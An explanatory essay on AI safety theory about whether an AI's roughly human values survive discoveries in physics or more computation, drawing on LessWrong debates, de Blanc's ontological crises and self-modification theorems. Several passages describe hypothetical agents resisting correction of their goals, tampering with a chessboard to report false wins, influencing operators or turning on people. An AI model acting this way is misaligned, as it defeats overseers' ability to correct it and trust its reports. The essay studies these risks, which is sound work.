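# Whether an AI's human-like values would survive new physics or more computation

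## What does it mean for an AI's values to survive a discovery?

People trying to design a safe AI have to make assumptions about the world it will act in, such as what matter is made of or how much a computer can calculate. An AI more capable than its designers might discover that some of those assumptions are false. It is an open question in AI safety theory whether an AI with roughly human values would keep acting on those values after such a discovery, and whether the reasons for trusting it would still hold. The question mostly concerns hypothetical systems, and most of the writing on it is argument rather than experiment.

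The question took its present form in February 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had posted *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) and asked readers to find flaws in it. The post described an AI that would build a paperclip and otherwise leave the future much as it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. A commenter called Shmi suggested that the AI might copy the universe and turn the copy into paperclips. Armstrong replied that this would require breaking the laws of physics, and he added to the post that the AI obeys them. Shmi answered that it would break only the laws as we now know them, and that the AI might build a wormhole even within those laws.

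Armstrong conceded that the design would fail if the AI could break physics as people understand it. (He kept the general idea, and *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) looks for a definition of low impact that would restrain even an AI with a dangerous goal.) But he thought the objection reached much further than his own design and might also apply to a Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are close enough to human values that its success is good for people. Armstrong wrote that an AI that could break its designers' definitions would not be safe, even if the definitions looked perfect. Another commenter, Larks, added that nobody expects arithmetic to turn out inconsistent, whereas the current model of physics seems very likely to be wrong.

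Yudkowsky wrote, "I wouldn't hurt people if I discovered I could violate the laws of physics," and asked why a Friendly AI should. When someone asked why he could draw conclusions about a machine from his own case, a commenter called gjm replied that "Friendly", as Yudkowsky uses the word, already implies a utility function somewhat like a human one. gjm saw no obvious reason why new physics should stop an AI from acting on that function, any more than news about other planets or an episode of "The Simpsons" would.

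Then gjm suggested that this reply might miss Armstrong's point. The claim might be that a design only counts as friendly given certain assumptions about physics, not that a good AI would turn bad. A purported proof of friendliness might rely on a bound on how much computation the AI can do in given circumstances, how fast the number of intelligent agents in a region of spacetime can grow with the region's size, or how far noise can push the AI's real computations from the theoretical model of them. If such a bound is wrong, the proof doesn't apply to the actual AI.

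gjm went on to imagine how the two men would continue. Yudkowsky would say that designers should not lean on such assumptions. Armstrong would say that there may be too many of them, too well hidden, and that the best anyone can manage may fall well short of a proof. Armstrong himself, when he replied, said he was more worried about definitions: what happens when the AI finds that its definition of "human" is flawed?

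The rule that gjm attributed to Yudkowsky is close to one Yudkowsky had proposed twelve years earlier. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, since such a solution might work for a while but would fail in the long term. He used the example of a toll bridge, where a cautious revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Designers of a Friendly AI should be cautious in the engineer's way, expecting drastic changes in its intelligence and its view of the world and wanting friendliness that lasts through them. He even wanted friendliness to last through radiation flipping bits in the hardware, which is similar to gjm's worry about noise. Setting this standard does not show that any design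 can meet it.

### Goals, models and limits

Theorists often describe an AI of this kind by its utility function, a rule that gives each possible state or history of the world a number. The agent also has a model of the world, from which it works out how probable each outcome is under each action open to it. For an action *a* and outcomes *w*, the expected utility is

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. The agent takes the action for which this total is highest. News about physics normally enters through P, the probabilities. U, the part that stands for what the agent wants, can stay exactly as it was while the choice of action changes completely.

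This is why the difference between terminal and instrumental values matters here. An agent wants what it values terminally for its own sake, and what it values instrumentally only as a means to something else. In Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a shopper wants chocolate, therefore wants to drive to the supermarket, and therefore wants the car keys. The radio then reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. The shopper immediately has no more reason to want the keys, but still likes chocolate as much as before.

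Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of this in 2001. Suppose an agent rates having A 14.81 points above not having A. Other things being equal, an event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A inherits 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29 points. If the agent learns that the event has only a 10 per cent chance of leading to A, the inherited value drops to about 1.48, but the value of A doesn't change.

Suppose a doctor who has never heard of germs goes from patient to patient without washing her hands. When she learns that germs cause disease and that her hands carry them, she starts to scrub and to boil her instruments. Her behaviour has changed, but she still wants her patients to recover. Another doctor may stop caring about her patients and go on washing her hands to keep her job. So whether an AI's behaviour changed after a discovery would not show whether its values had survived.

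It can be hard to tell which values are terminal, meaning valued for their own sake. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where political parties fight bitterly over which side of the road people should drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, but the inhabitants would still call it a moral question. An AI that learned its goals from them might mistake "keep to the right" for a terminal value and hold on to it even after the evidence favored the left.

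An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things and states its model uses to describe the world, such as atoms and forces or people and promises. If the agent's utility function is written in terms that it later comes to think are false, the literature calls this an ontological crisis. In the 2013 thread, JGWeissman distinguished such a crisis from ignorance. Shmi had given the example of a paperclip-making AI that doesn't know general relativity, piles up too many paperclips and loses them all in a black hole. JGWeissman replied that this AI has made a bad prediction, and that it would be in an ontological crisis if it learned the new physics and then became confused about what a paperclip is.

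How much computation an agent has also makes a difference. A bounded agent has a limited amount, as any real machine does, while an unbounded agent is an idealisation with as much as it needs. The best-known unbounded agent is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which no computer can run in full. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its observations. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and these weights make up the universal prior. AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, where reward is a number it receives along with its observations.

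In one sense, new physics can hardly surprise such an agent, because every computable physics was on its list from the beginning and evidence only moves weight from some entries to others. (The list would not include a physics that allowed hypercomputation, which means computing functions that no ordinary computer could compute however long it ran.) A bounded agent works with only a handful of models, and the true one may be missing or have almost no weight, as Larks feared. It may have to build a new model partway through its life and then work out what its old goal means in the new model. AIXI avoids this difficulty only because its goal is a number on an input channel and has nothing to do with people, and a goal is not worth having just because it would survive any discovery.

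### Four failures

"The AI's values did not survive" can describe at least four different events.

- The AI's motive changes. It learns that it can break the laws of physics and, in gjm's caricature of the worry, goes mad with power.
- The goal loses its reference. An AI has the goal of preserving certain arrangements of particles, and then learns that the world contains no particles of the kind its goal mentions.
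- A safety argument turns out to have a false premise. The designers trusted an AI because no computer could predict the chaotic gas around its box, and the AI finds a way to build one that can.
- Greater power exposes an error that was always in the goal. An AI with the goal of making people happy helps them in ordinary ways until it is able to put everybody on a dopamine drip.

The drip is an old example in this literature. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay hostile to such scenarios, quotes a version from a 2013 FAQ by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser argued that a machine with benevolent motives could go wrong when it discovered implications of its decision criteria that its designers had not foreseen. This can happen without any change in the machine's values.

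In the formula, a changed motive is a change in U. When reference fails, U stays the same but is not defined for the kind of outcomes in the agent's new model. A false premise is a mistake in the designers' reasoning about which action the agent would choose. They may have misjudged either the probabilities or the range of actions open to it. An old error comes to light when the agent becomes able to reach outcomes that U had always rated too highly.

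People can therefore come to harm even if an AI's values survive a discovery. Yudkowsky's remark about himself has some force as a reply to the fear that an AI's motives will change, but it does very little for a designer whose proof assumed the wrong limit on computation. A proof that assumes nothing about physics would also be no comfort if it proved that the AI will faithfully pursue a badly chosen goal.

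Real cases might not fit these categories neatly. An AI that has lost the reference of its goal will presumably still act, and if it attaches the goal to the wrong part of its new model, its motives will appear to everyone else to have changed. Armstrong described a similar case in the thread, in which an ontological crisis might shift a Friendly AI's goals slightly in the wrong direction. Because the AI is a maximiser, it might then pursue a universe with no people in it, even if it ranked happy people leading worthwhile lives only just below that.

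### What "approximately human-like" leaves open

That example depends on the word "roughly" in "roughly human values". Two sets of values can match in every case anyone has checked and still differ in cases nobody has met. Another commenter in the thread, CCC, imagined an AI that spends its early life surrounded only by metal, and whose makers define "paperclip" by shape alone. The AI then gets out, comes across a lake, finds that water freezes, and starts making paperclips from ice. It had never been wrong about any object in its old surroundings, because everything there was metal and the definition didn't need to specify the material.

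The same gap could exist in an AI with more serious goals. If it had learned what "person" or "harm" means from ordinary life on Earth, its judgments there might match human ones, but that agreement wouldn't determine how it would judge a mind copied a million times. New physics or much more computation would matter because they would make such cases possible. An AI's values could be approximately human, in that they agree with people's on familiar cases, and still fail on these strange ones. Testing on familiar cases can't distinguish such an AI from one that would match people on the strange cases too.

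Human values aren't fixed either. The Alignment Forum's entry *Terminal Value* says that the terminal value of an AI with a utility function is to maximise that function, but that nobody knows how far the concept applies to living things. It adds that people cannot fully introspect their terminal values, which are often contradictory and changeable. An AI might copy those values faithfully, contradictions included. Or it might turn them into a single consistent function, which would mean settling questions that people have left open, and those choices might not show until the world looked very different.

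It is also unclear what ought to survive. If people would change their minds about a case after learning the new physics, an AI that keeps their earlier opinion is loyal to what they used to think but mistaken by the standard of what they would think now. In 2001, Yudkowsky favored following the programmers' intentions. He argued that even after a catastrophic surprise that remade people's whole philosophy, a truly perfect Friendly AI should make the decision that common sense would call friendly, and a real one should at least be sensitive to what its programmers intended. By that test, an AI could keep its goal word for word and still fail, because the definition no longer matched what the programmers meant by it.

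## Would an AI with good values have a reason to abandon them?

Suppose the designers gave the AI a utility function, U, that expresses good values and still makes sense in whatever physics the AI discovers. Would the discovery give the AI a reason to want something else?

The standard argument that it wouldn't takes only a few steps. It starts from the case of the doctor who learned about germs: a new fact changes which actions serve a goal and leaves the goal as it was. Now say the AI runs a hospital, wants the patients to recover, and considers rewriting itself so that it wants empty wards instead. It expects 900 of next year's 1,000 patients to recover if it keeps its goal, and 100 if it rewrites itself, since an AI that wants empty wards will find it quicker to turn people away. The AI making this choice still wants recoveries, so it prefers 900 to 100 and leaves its goal alone. The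 rewritten AI would be very pleased with its empty wards, but that carries no weight in the decision, which comes down to whether

E[U | later self pursues U] > E[U | later self pursues U′]

where U′ is the new goal. Both sides measure the future by U. News about physics changes the probabilities on both sides, but it gives the AI a reason to change its goal only if the change would lead to a better future as U measures it. That is an odd thing for a fact about physics to bring about.

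The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, concluded that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification, though he allowed that some exceptional systems will want to modify theirs. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a designer could in principle remove it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the tendency to protect goals from modification "goal-content integrity" and applies it only to final goals, which are what an agent values for its own sake.

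The restriction to final goals matters because an AI might behave well only as a means to some other goal. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi and can do so best by cooperating with people. If it later expects to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it will turn on people immediately, even though its final goal hasn't changed. New physics could easily change an AI's situation in this way.

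Bostrom also lists four circumstances in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. If other agents can see its goals, it may gain by having different ones. For example, an AI facing blackmail might give itself an overwhelming aversion to giving in and let the blackmailers verify this. An agent may also change its goals to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about them. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming a compassionate agent. Finally, it may delete part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes more resources than the small chance of needing it justifies.

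Two footnotes add further cases in which an agent might change its goal. An agent that changes its ontology may have to translate its old goal into the new ontology. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose might adopt an altruistic goal towards them, hoping to learn that they have done the same. Bostrom notes that it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal.

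Deletion looks like the most worrying of these for an AI that may be wrong about physics. Suppose its values include a view about how to treat copied minds, and it is almost certain that nobody can copy a mind. It then expects to lose almost nothing by deleting the view. If it later discovers that copying is easy, it no longer has the view it needs. In this case a good agent reasoning correctly deletes some of its good values, though this may be rare, since a powerful AI would probably have little need to save storage.

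### When a proof of friendliness fails

In the 2013 discussion of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a commenter asked Yudkowsky what would happen if the assumptions behind the mathematics he was working on didn't match the physics. The commenter suggested that this would invalidate the proof of friendliness, leaving no guarantee of how the AI would behave.

Yudkowsky replied that a flaw in a proof doesn't make its conclusion false. A bridge usually stays up even if the engineer's safety calculation contains a mistake. He thought the danger depends on whether some intelligence is searching for a way to exploit the flaw. A broken lock on a cell is a serious problem because the prisoner tries the door. A Friendly AI isn't looking for ways to stop being friendly, and it isn't trying to change its own preferences by making its servers violate the assumed laws of physics. Yudkowsky said that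 if a design gives the AI an instrumental reason to do that, the designers have already done something wrong.

This is a good answer to the idea that an AI would be waiting for a loophole. It is less helpful against accidents, such as unintended hardware errors. The commenter also said he hadn't meant an active search. He was thinking of an AI that can't tell whether something good in its model universe is good in the actual one. The reply was that this is the problem of ontological shifts, a separate set of issues.

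Armstrong answered Yudkowsky with the case of a maximiser whose goal slips a little and which then eliminates people. Whether a small slip would be enough depends on what "small" means. Suppose we rate every possible outcome from 0 to 100, and the slipped utility function never differs from the correct one by more than 2 points. The AI chooses the outcome that its own function rates highest. It can have overrated this outcome by at most 2 points and underrated the best outcome by at most 2, so people lose no more than 4 points. An AI with a slip this small would not choose a universe without people unless people rated such a universe within 4 points of the best.

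But a slip can also be small in the sense that it shows only in unfamiliar cases, like the error in CCC's paperclip definition. The AI might replace a flawed definition of "human" with one that fits everybody alive but also fits something much easier to make. The two definitions could give scores nearly 100 points apart for a universe full of the substitute. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't help here, because even an AI with no wish to escape its goal searches for the outcome it rates highest, and that search can lead it straight to the outcome its goal overrates.

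In another reply in the thread, a commenter agreed that the danger exists but said that all AIs face it, not just Friendly AI. In the commenter's view, designers have to specify the preference ordering well enough and keep it stable enough. The commenter also thought that AIs would have to settle for less than maximising anyway, since true maximisation is impossible, but that this limit would need to be kept stable too, because an agent content with "good enough" may turn into a maximiser.

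### Would deeper understanding undermine the goal?

The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that an AI would keep its goals as it came to understand the world. He granted that the usual argument for keeping them sounds plausible, since nobody would choose a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill the people they love. But children become much more intelligent as they grow up and often drop their childhood goals. Tegmark knew of no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence, and thought there might even be hints that more intelligent people are more inclined to change their goals. A better model of the world might help an AI pursue its old goals, but it might also show that they were misguided or undefined, as with a goal about immortal souls.

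Tegmark also expected an AI to study itself, and he compared what might follow with how humans have treated the goal of passing on their genes. Evolution optimised humans for that goal, but a brain with limited resources could not calculate how many surviving offspring each action would produce. Humans instead evolved rough preferences that worked fairly well where their ancestors lived, such as desires for sex and sweet food. Now that people understand what these preferences were for, they still satisfy them, but they use contraceptives and drink diet soda. Few are eager to donate sperm or eggs, although that would be a highly efficient way to have descendants. Tegmark suggested that an AI might likewise understand the goal programmed into it, find it banal and look for loopholes.

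Yudkowsky answered by email in September 2014, and Tegmark published the answer with his permission. Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection gave people a desire for sex, not the goal of maximising their descendants. People who use contraceptives are therefore not rejecting a terminal value they once had, so the example doesn't show that agents reject their goals when they learn where those goals came from. Rules of thumb also don't have to override the goal they serve. Deep Blue's programmers gave queens and control of the center a default value, but the chess computer would still sacrifice both to get checkmate.

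Yudkowsky seems right about contraception. But if designers train an AI by selecting for behavior that works in familiar surroundings, as evolution did with people, the AI may acquire rough preferences that match the intended goal only in those surroundings. It could then keep its preferences through any discovery and still fail to serve that goal, much as people who drink diet soda satisfy a taste for sweetness without getting the calories. Tegmark's point about children is weaker, because the argument for persistence is about an agent that can foresee changes to its goals and prevent them. A child doesn't foresee how growing up will change its goals and has little power to prevent it.

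Yudkowsky insisted on this condition. He claimed that most AIs that don't destroy themselves will eventually settle at a stable point, where they have coherent goals and can precisely predict the effects of their modifications. Before then, an AI might be a collection of heuristics that modify one another, until the part that first learns to reason about the consequences of changing code takes over the rest. He did not claim that any "stupid young AI" would be smart enough to preserve its values when it modified itself, and he called the behavior of AIs that haven't reached the stable point a big part of the problem of Friendly AI.

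So an AI could reach a stable point with values quite different from those it started with. If its roughly human values were scattered across many heuristics, the heuristic that took over might contain only a few of those values. Tegmark said he agreed with Yudkowsky's points, and both thought building a Friendly AI would be hard. Neither had experimental evidence of how often an early AI would lose its values before reaching stability.

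### When a perfect planner leaves its goal alone

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) derives mathematical conditions for goal preservation. At each step, the paper's agent acts on the world and also chooses the utility function, or the policy, that it will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The agent gets between 0 and 1 points per step and discounts future points, multiplying their value by γ, a number less than 1, for each step of delay. Its discounted total is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 points if γ is 0.99.

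The running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that awards the full score whatever happens. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future.

- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It types the command, because it can then expect a full score forever.
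- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its own behavior as if modifications had no effect on it. It is indifferent to the command and may type it by accident.
- A "realistic" agent judges by its present utility function and correctly predicts what a modified version of itself would do. It sees that its later self would stop trying to win, and doesn't type the command.

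Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard's earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that requirement and showed that the agent makes only harmless modifications however it breaks ties.

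They describe the good performance of realistic agents as "nearly tautological", and it follows mostly from the assumptions. The agent always finds the best action. It knows how each modification would affect its behavior, and neither its predictions nor its utility function depends on the modifications themselves. The model also leaves out the hardest part of a discovery in physics, which is that the agent's goal might no longer be defined. The agent starts out with a prediction for what would follow every possible history of actions and observations, and its utility function assigns each history a number, so its goal stays defined even when an observation surprises it.

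The same theorem has unwelcome consequences if the original goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If it is meant to learn its values from people over time, it may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. An AI with only roughly human values could therefore resist having its mistakes corrected when a discovery had made them dangerous. The theorem also doesn't prevent the chess agent from tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened.

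A more recent objection is that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to its ends. It no longer has that goal, and instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to pursue goals they don't have. This can be true even though keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely.

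Critics replied that deciding to abandon a goal is itself an action, which the agent takes while it still has the goal. This seems right for a realistic agent, which scores the whole future by its present utility function and would give a low score to abandoning its goal. An agent that cares only about the current step has no such reason to keep its goal. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that every rational agent would preserve its goals, but it gives no reason to expect an AI that plans ahead for people's welfare to stop caring about them. Such an AI might also have a moral reason to keep its goals. Southan and colleagues allow that an agent that believes an outcome is wrong might have a reason not to change its goals in a way that would later lead it to cause that outcome.

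### Agents that make small mistakes

No real machine always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied four defects in the agent from Everitt and colleagues' model: choosing slightly worse actions than the best ones, having a slightly wrong utility function, making slightly wrong predictions, and discounting the future too steeply. They found that self-modification can make the damage from bad choices grow exponentially, while the damage from the other three defects stays within a fixed limit.

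The reason is discounting. Call an agent an ε-optimiser if its choice at the start is worth at most ε points less than the best one. Suppose it modifies itself in a way that will cost δ points from step t onwards. Seen from the start, this loss is only γ^(t−1) × δ, and the agent can accept it as long as that is no more than ε. The loss when step t arrives can therefore be as large as

δ = ε / γ^(t−1)

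up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). Take γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, so that at the start the agent falls short by no more than a ten-thousandth of the possible total. The loss it can accept doubles about every 69 steps, and after 917 steps it can lose everything. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, this takes only 66 steps.

If people really cared so little about the future, they would have no reason to complain. But Tětek and colleagues note that designers may make an agent discount the future only because long-term planning takes too much computation. The designers themselves may care a great deal about the long term.

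The other three defects don't compound, because the agent always makes the best choice by its own, nearly correct standards, and so never modifies itself in a way that looks worse to it. The fixed limit on the loss can still be high. With the same γ, an agent whose utility for each step is off by at most 0.01 loses no more than 2 points out of 100. But if its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to 0.01, the limit is about 99.5 points, and Tětek and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is at least half that. An AI with slightly wrong beliefs about physics could do enormous damage without any change in what it wants. The 2-point limit also holds only if the utility function is nearly right for every possible history, including the strange ones that a new physics would make possible.

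These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim every such agent would do so badly. They assume the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and nobody can correct it. They suspect more realistic models would behave similarly over long periods, but leave random errors and other questions to future work.

An AI that gains computation gradually is in a bad position on this analysis, because it makes more mistakes at the beginning. It may also have to discount the future more steeply then because it can't plan far ahead, which speeds up the deterioration. If it modifies itself at that stage, the modified AI gets the later computation, and nothing in the model restores its original goal. More computation might only make it better at pursuing whatever it wants by then. It would be safer for the AI to wait to modify itself until it can predict the results well, but Tětek and colleagues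 point out that an AI can also modify itself indirectly, by influencing its operators or exploiting bugs. They ask whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model the knowledge might not help, because the agent can make the same mistakes when it reasons about its mistakes.

A small variation on one of their examples shows how an unlikely discovery could trigger harm from a self-modification made long before. As before, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, and the agent gives some observation a probability of one in ten thousand. It modifies itself so that it will lose 99 of the 100 available points if it makes that observation, and act normally if it doesn't. The expected loss is 0.0099 points, which is less than ε, so the agent still counts as an ε-optimiser. If an AI gives the true laws of physics a negligible probability, as Larks feared, the first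 clear evidence for those laws could be such an observation.

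## What happens when the thing valued is missing from the new physics?

An AI can be determined to keep its goal and still find that the goal no longer makes sense. Suppose engineers build an agent to hold a region of space at a certain temperature. They teach it classical physics, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and write its utility function, the rule it uses to score states of the world, in terms of that movement. The agent later switches to a quantum model, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It still has its utility function, but the function is defined in terms of things that the new model doesn't contain.

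The example comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), named the ontological crisis and proposed a way to resolve it. He argued that an agent has to resolve such a crisis before it can plan, because it can't compare the results of its actions until it can score them.

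### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc considered worlds with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The new state depends on the old state and the action, possibly with some randomness, and the reading depends only on the new state.

Tables of probabilities can describe such a model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, in which each column gives the probability of each next state from one current state. A single output matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A model with n states, m actions and s possible readings therefore has m matrices of size n × n and one of size s × n.

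Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The agent's utility function, U, covers only the states of O₀, so to score a state of O₁ the agent first has to say which old state it corresponds to. De Blanc used a map for this, φ, which runs from the new states back to the old ones. The map is stochastic, meaning that it can divide a new state among several old ones. If φᵢⱼ is the probability with which new state j counts as old state i, the new state's utility is

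U′(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ × U(i)

which is the old utility function composed with φ.

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc wanted it to depend only on how the two models behave, not on what their states are called. If the models are the same apart from those names, φ should match their states one to one, and if they are nearly the same, it should nearly do so. He therefore added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new (it need not be a true inverse), so that each model could be used to approximate the other's predictions. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent could translate the new model's state into the old model, predict the result there and translate it back, and the answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

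De Blanc measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution P and an approximation Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × log₂(P(i) / Q(i))

This is the average number of extra bits needed to record events that follow P with a code designed for Q. If a coin is fair and the approximation gives heads a 90 per cent chance, the divergence is about 0.74 bits per toss. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and infinite if Q rules out something that can happen under P. For matrices, de Blanc added up the divergences of the columns, then looked for the φ and φ⁻¹ that make this total as small as possible:

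Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula as printed has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, so the sizes of the matrices don't fit. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

In a LessWrong discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, which isn't symmetrical. If the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the approximation treats it as fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits, compared with 0.74 when the roles are reversed. The asymmetry doesn't bias the total towards either model, because the total includes the divergence in both directions. But de Blanc gave no reason for preferring this measure to others, and another measure might select a different φ and so a different goal.

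### Four cells that turn out to be five

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc thought it most plausible that the agent should now stand at the right end of the longer corridor. At a stretch, he could also accept the cell next to it. His program started from random maps and improved them step by step, and it settled on different answers in different runs. This is φ from the best of ten runs:

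| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells match the old end cells, and the new middle cell counts as about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. Since the old goal gave 1 point to old cell 4 and nothing to the others, the new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, as shown in the bottom row of the table. The agent therefore goes to the right end, as it should.

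The right end is an easy case, though, because the agent's sensors can identify it in both models. De Blanc didn't work through the case where the goal is old cell 3, but his matrix would give the new cells utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent would then prefer new cell 4 and value new cell 3 about half as much.

Whether that is right depends on why the designers chose the cell. If they wanted the agent one step from the right end, perhaps because there is a door there, new cell 4 is correct. If they wanted it two steps from the left end, it should go to new cell 3. Both positions were the same cell when the corridor had four cells, and the utility function specified only the cell.

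The translation also creates a preference that the agent didn't have before. The agent can't stand still in the middle of the corridor, since its only actions are moves. In the old model, it could step back and forth between cell 3 and either neighbor and be on its goal half the time. In the new model, the translated utilities average 0.748 per step if it moves between cells 4 and 3, but 0.5 if it moves between 4 and 5. (These averages are also calculated from de Blanc's matrix.) The agent will therefore keep to the middle of the corridor.

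De Blanc wrote that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the old cells, which each come back as themselves at least 85 per cent of the time. The new middle cell does so only about 28 per cent of the time, because the old model has no state for it.

### What the method leaves out

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said he wanted to open the subject rather than settle it. The method works only for finite state models, and the search for φ takes too much computation when the models are large. He left others to deal with continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors are replaced. Real physics would raise at least the problem of continuous models.

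One reader in the LessWrong discussion thought that looking for a specific algorithm was premature, because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another critic pointed out that a new theory often comes with its own translation. Special relativity, for example, replaced the old range of possible velocities with one that stops at the speed of light, and also explained how to combine velocities in the new range. An agent that has understood why the old theory worked so well may not need to search for φ.

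The same critic had a more serious objection, which applies even if φ is correct. An agent might believe that a line has ten positions, each better than the one before, and then discover that it has a hundred. If φ assigns ten new positions to each old one, the translated utility rises only once every ten positions. The agent then has no reason to move from position 91 to position 99, although anyone who wanted to reach the end of the line would. A stochastic φ can smooth the steps, but U′ is still an average of old scores, so it can't rank a newly discovered state above the best old state or below the worst, even if it belongs there.

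The critic suggested giving the agent preferences about utility functions, such as a preference for smooth or simple ones. These would help it choose between translations that fit the old goal equally well. They would also have to settle questions the old goal never raised, such as whether an agent that avoids risks with a resource it knows should also avoid risks with one it has just discovered. The critic thought this last question had no predetermined answer, and that designers who ignored such questions could expect surprises.

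De Blanc hoped that in practice the programmer would specify a family of ontologies and have the utility function translated into all of them before switching the agent on. The agent's goal would then be defined from the start under every physics on the list, which would remove the crisis if the list included the true physics.

### The diamond maximiser that believes only in atoms

An agent whose list doesn't include the truth might never notice that anything is wrong. *Ontology identification problem*, on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky started, illustrates this with an agent meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a good test because it seems easy to define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. If nobody can specify a goal this simple so that it survives new physics, there isn't much hope of doing so for "human welfare".

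AIXI itself can't have this goal, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs and there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside them. A designer could make it want pictures of diamonds, but then it might take control of its own webcam and show itself pictures. Arbital's example therefore changes the hypotheses. The new agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have imagined them in 1900. Every hypothesis represents carbon in the same way, so the agent can count the diamonds in any future it considers. (To avoid other difficulties, the example supposes that the agent runs on an indestructible hypercomputer and knows how its sensors are connected to the atoms.)

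Our universe isn't made of classical atoms, and AIXI-atomic eventually sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that quantum physics is true, because all its hypotheses describe universes made of classical atoms. Instead, it looks for the simplest such universe that would produce the same observations, and finds one containing a gigantic computer, itself built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam.

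The agent concludes that our world is a simulation running on a computer in an outer universe. This seems absurd to us, but it is the best explanation the agent can consider. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe. It has no reason to make more diamonds in our world, because it thinks they are only data in the simulation. Arbital leaves open how such an agent would behave.

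AIXI-atomic behaves exactly as if it cared only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. To see why, imagine a second agent that does believe in quarks but gives every universe made of quarks the same score, c, whatever happens there. Its expected utility for an action *a* is

EU(a) = P(atoms) × EU(a | atoms) + P(quarks) × c

As long as the agent can't affect which kind of universe it lives in, the last term is the same for every action and doesn't affect its choice. The agent therefore does whatever is best in the atomic universes, even if it thinks they are extremely unlikely. AIXI-atomic makes the same choices because it gives the quark universes zero probability.

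A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and count those nuclei instead. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says nobody has a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's φ is arguably a candidate, but only for worlds about as simple as his corridor.

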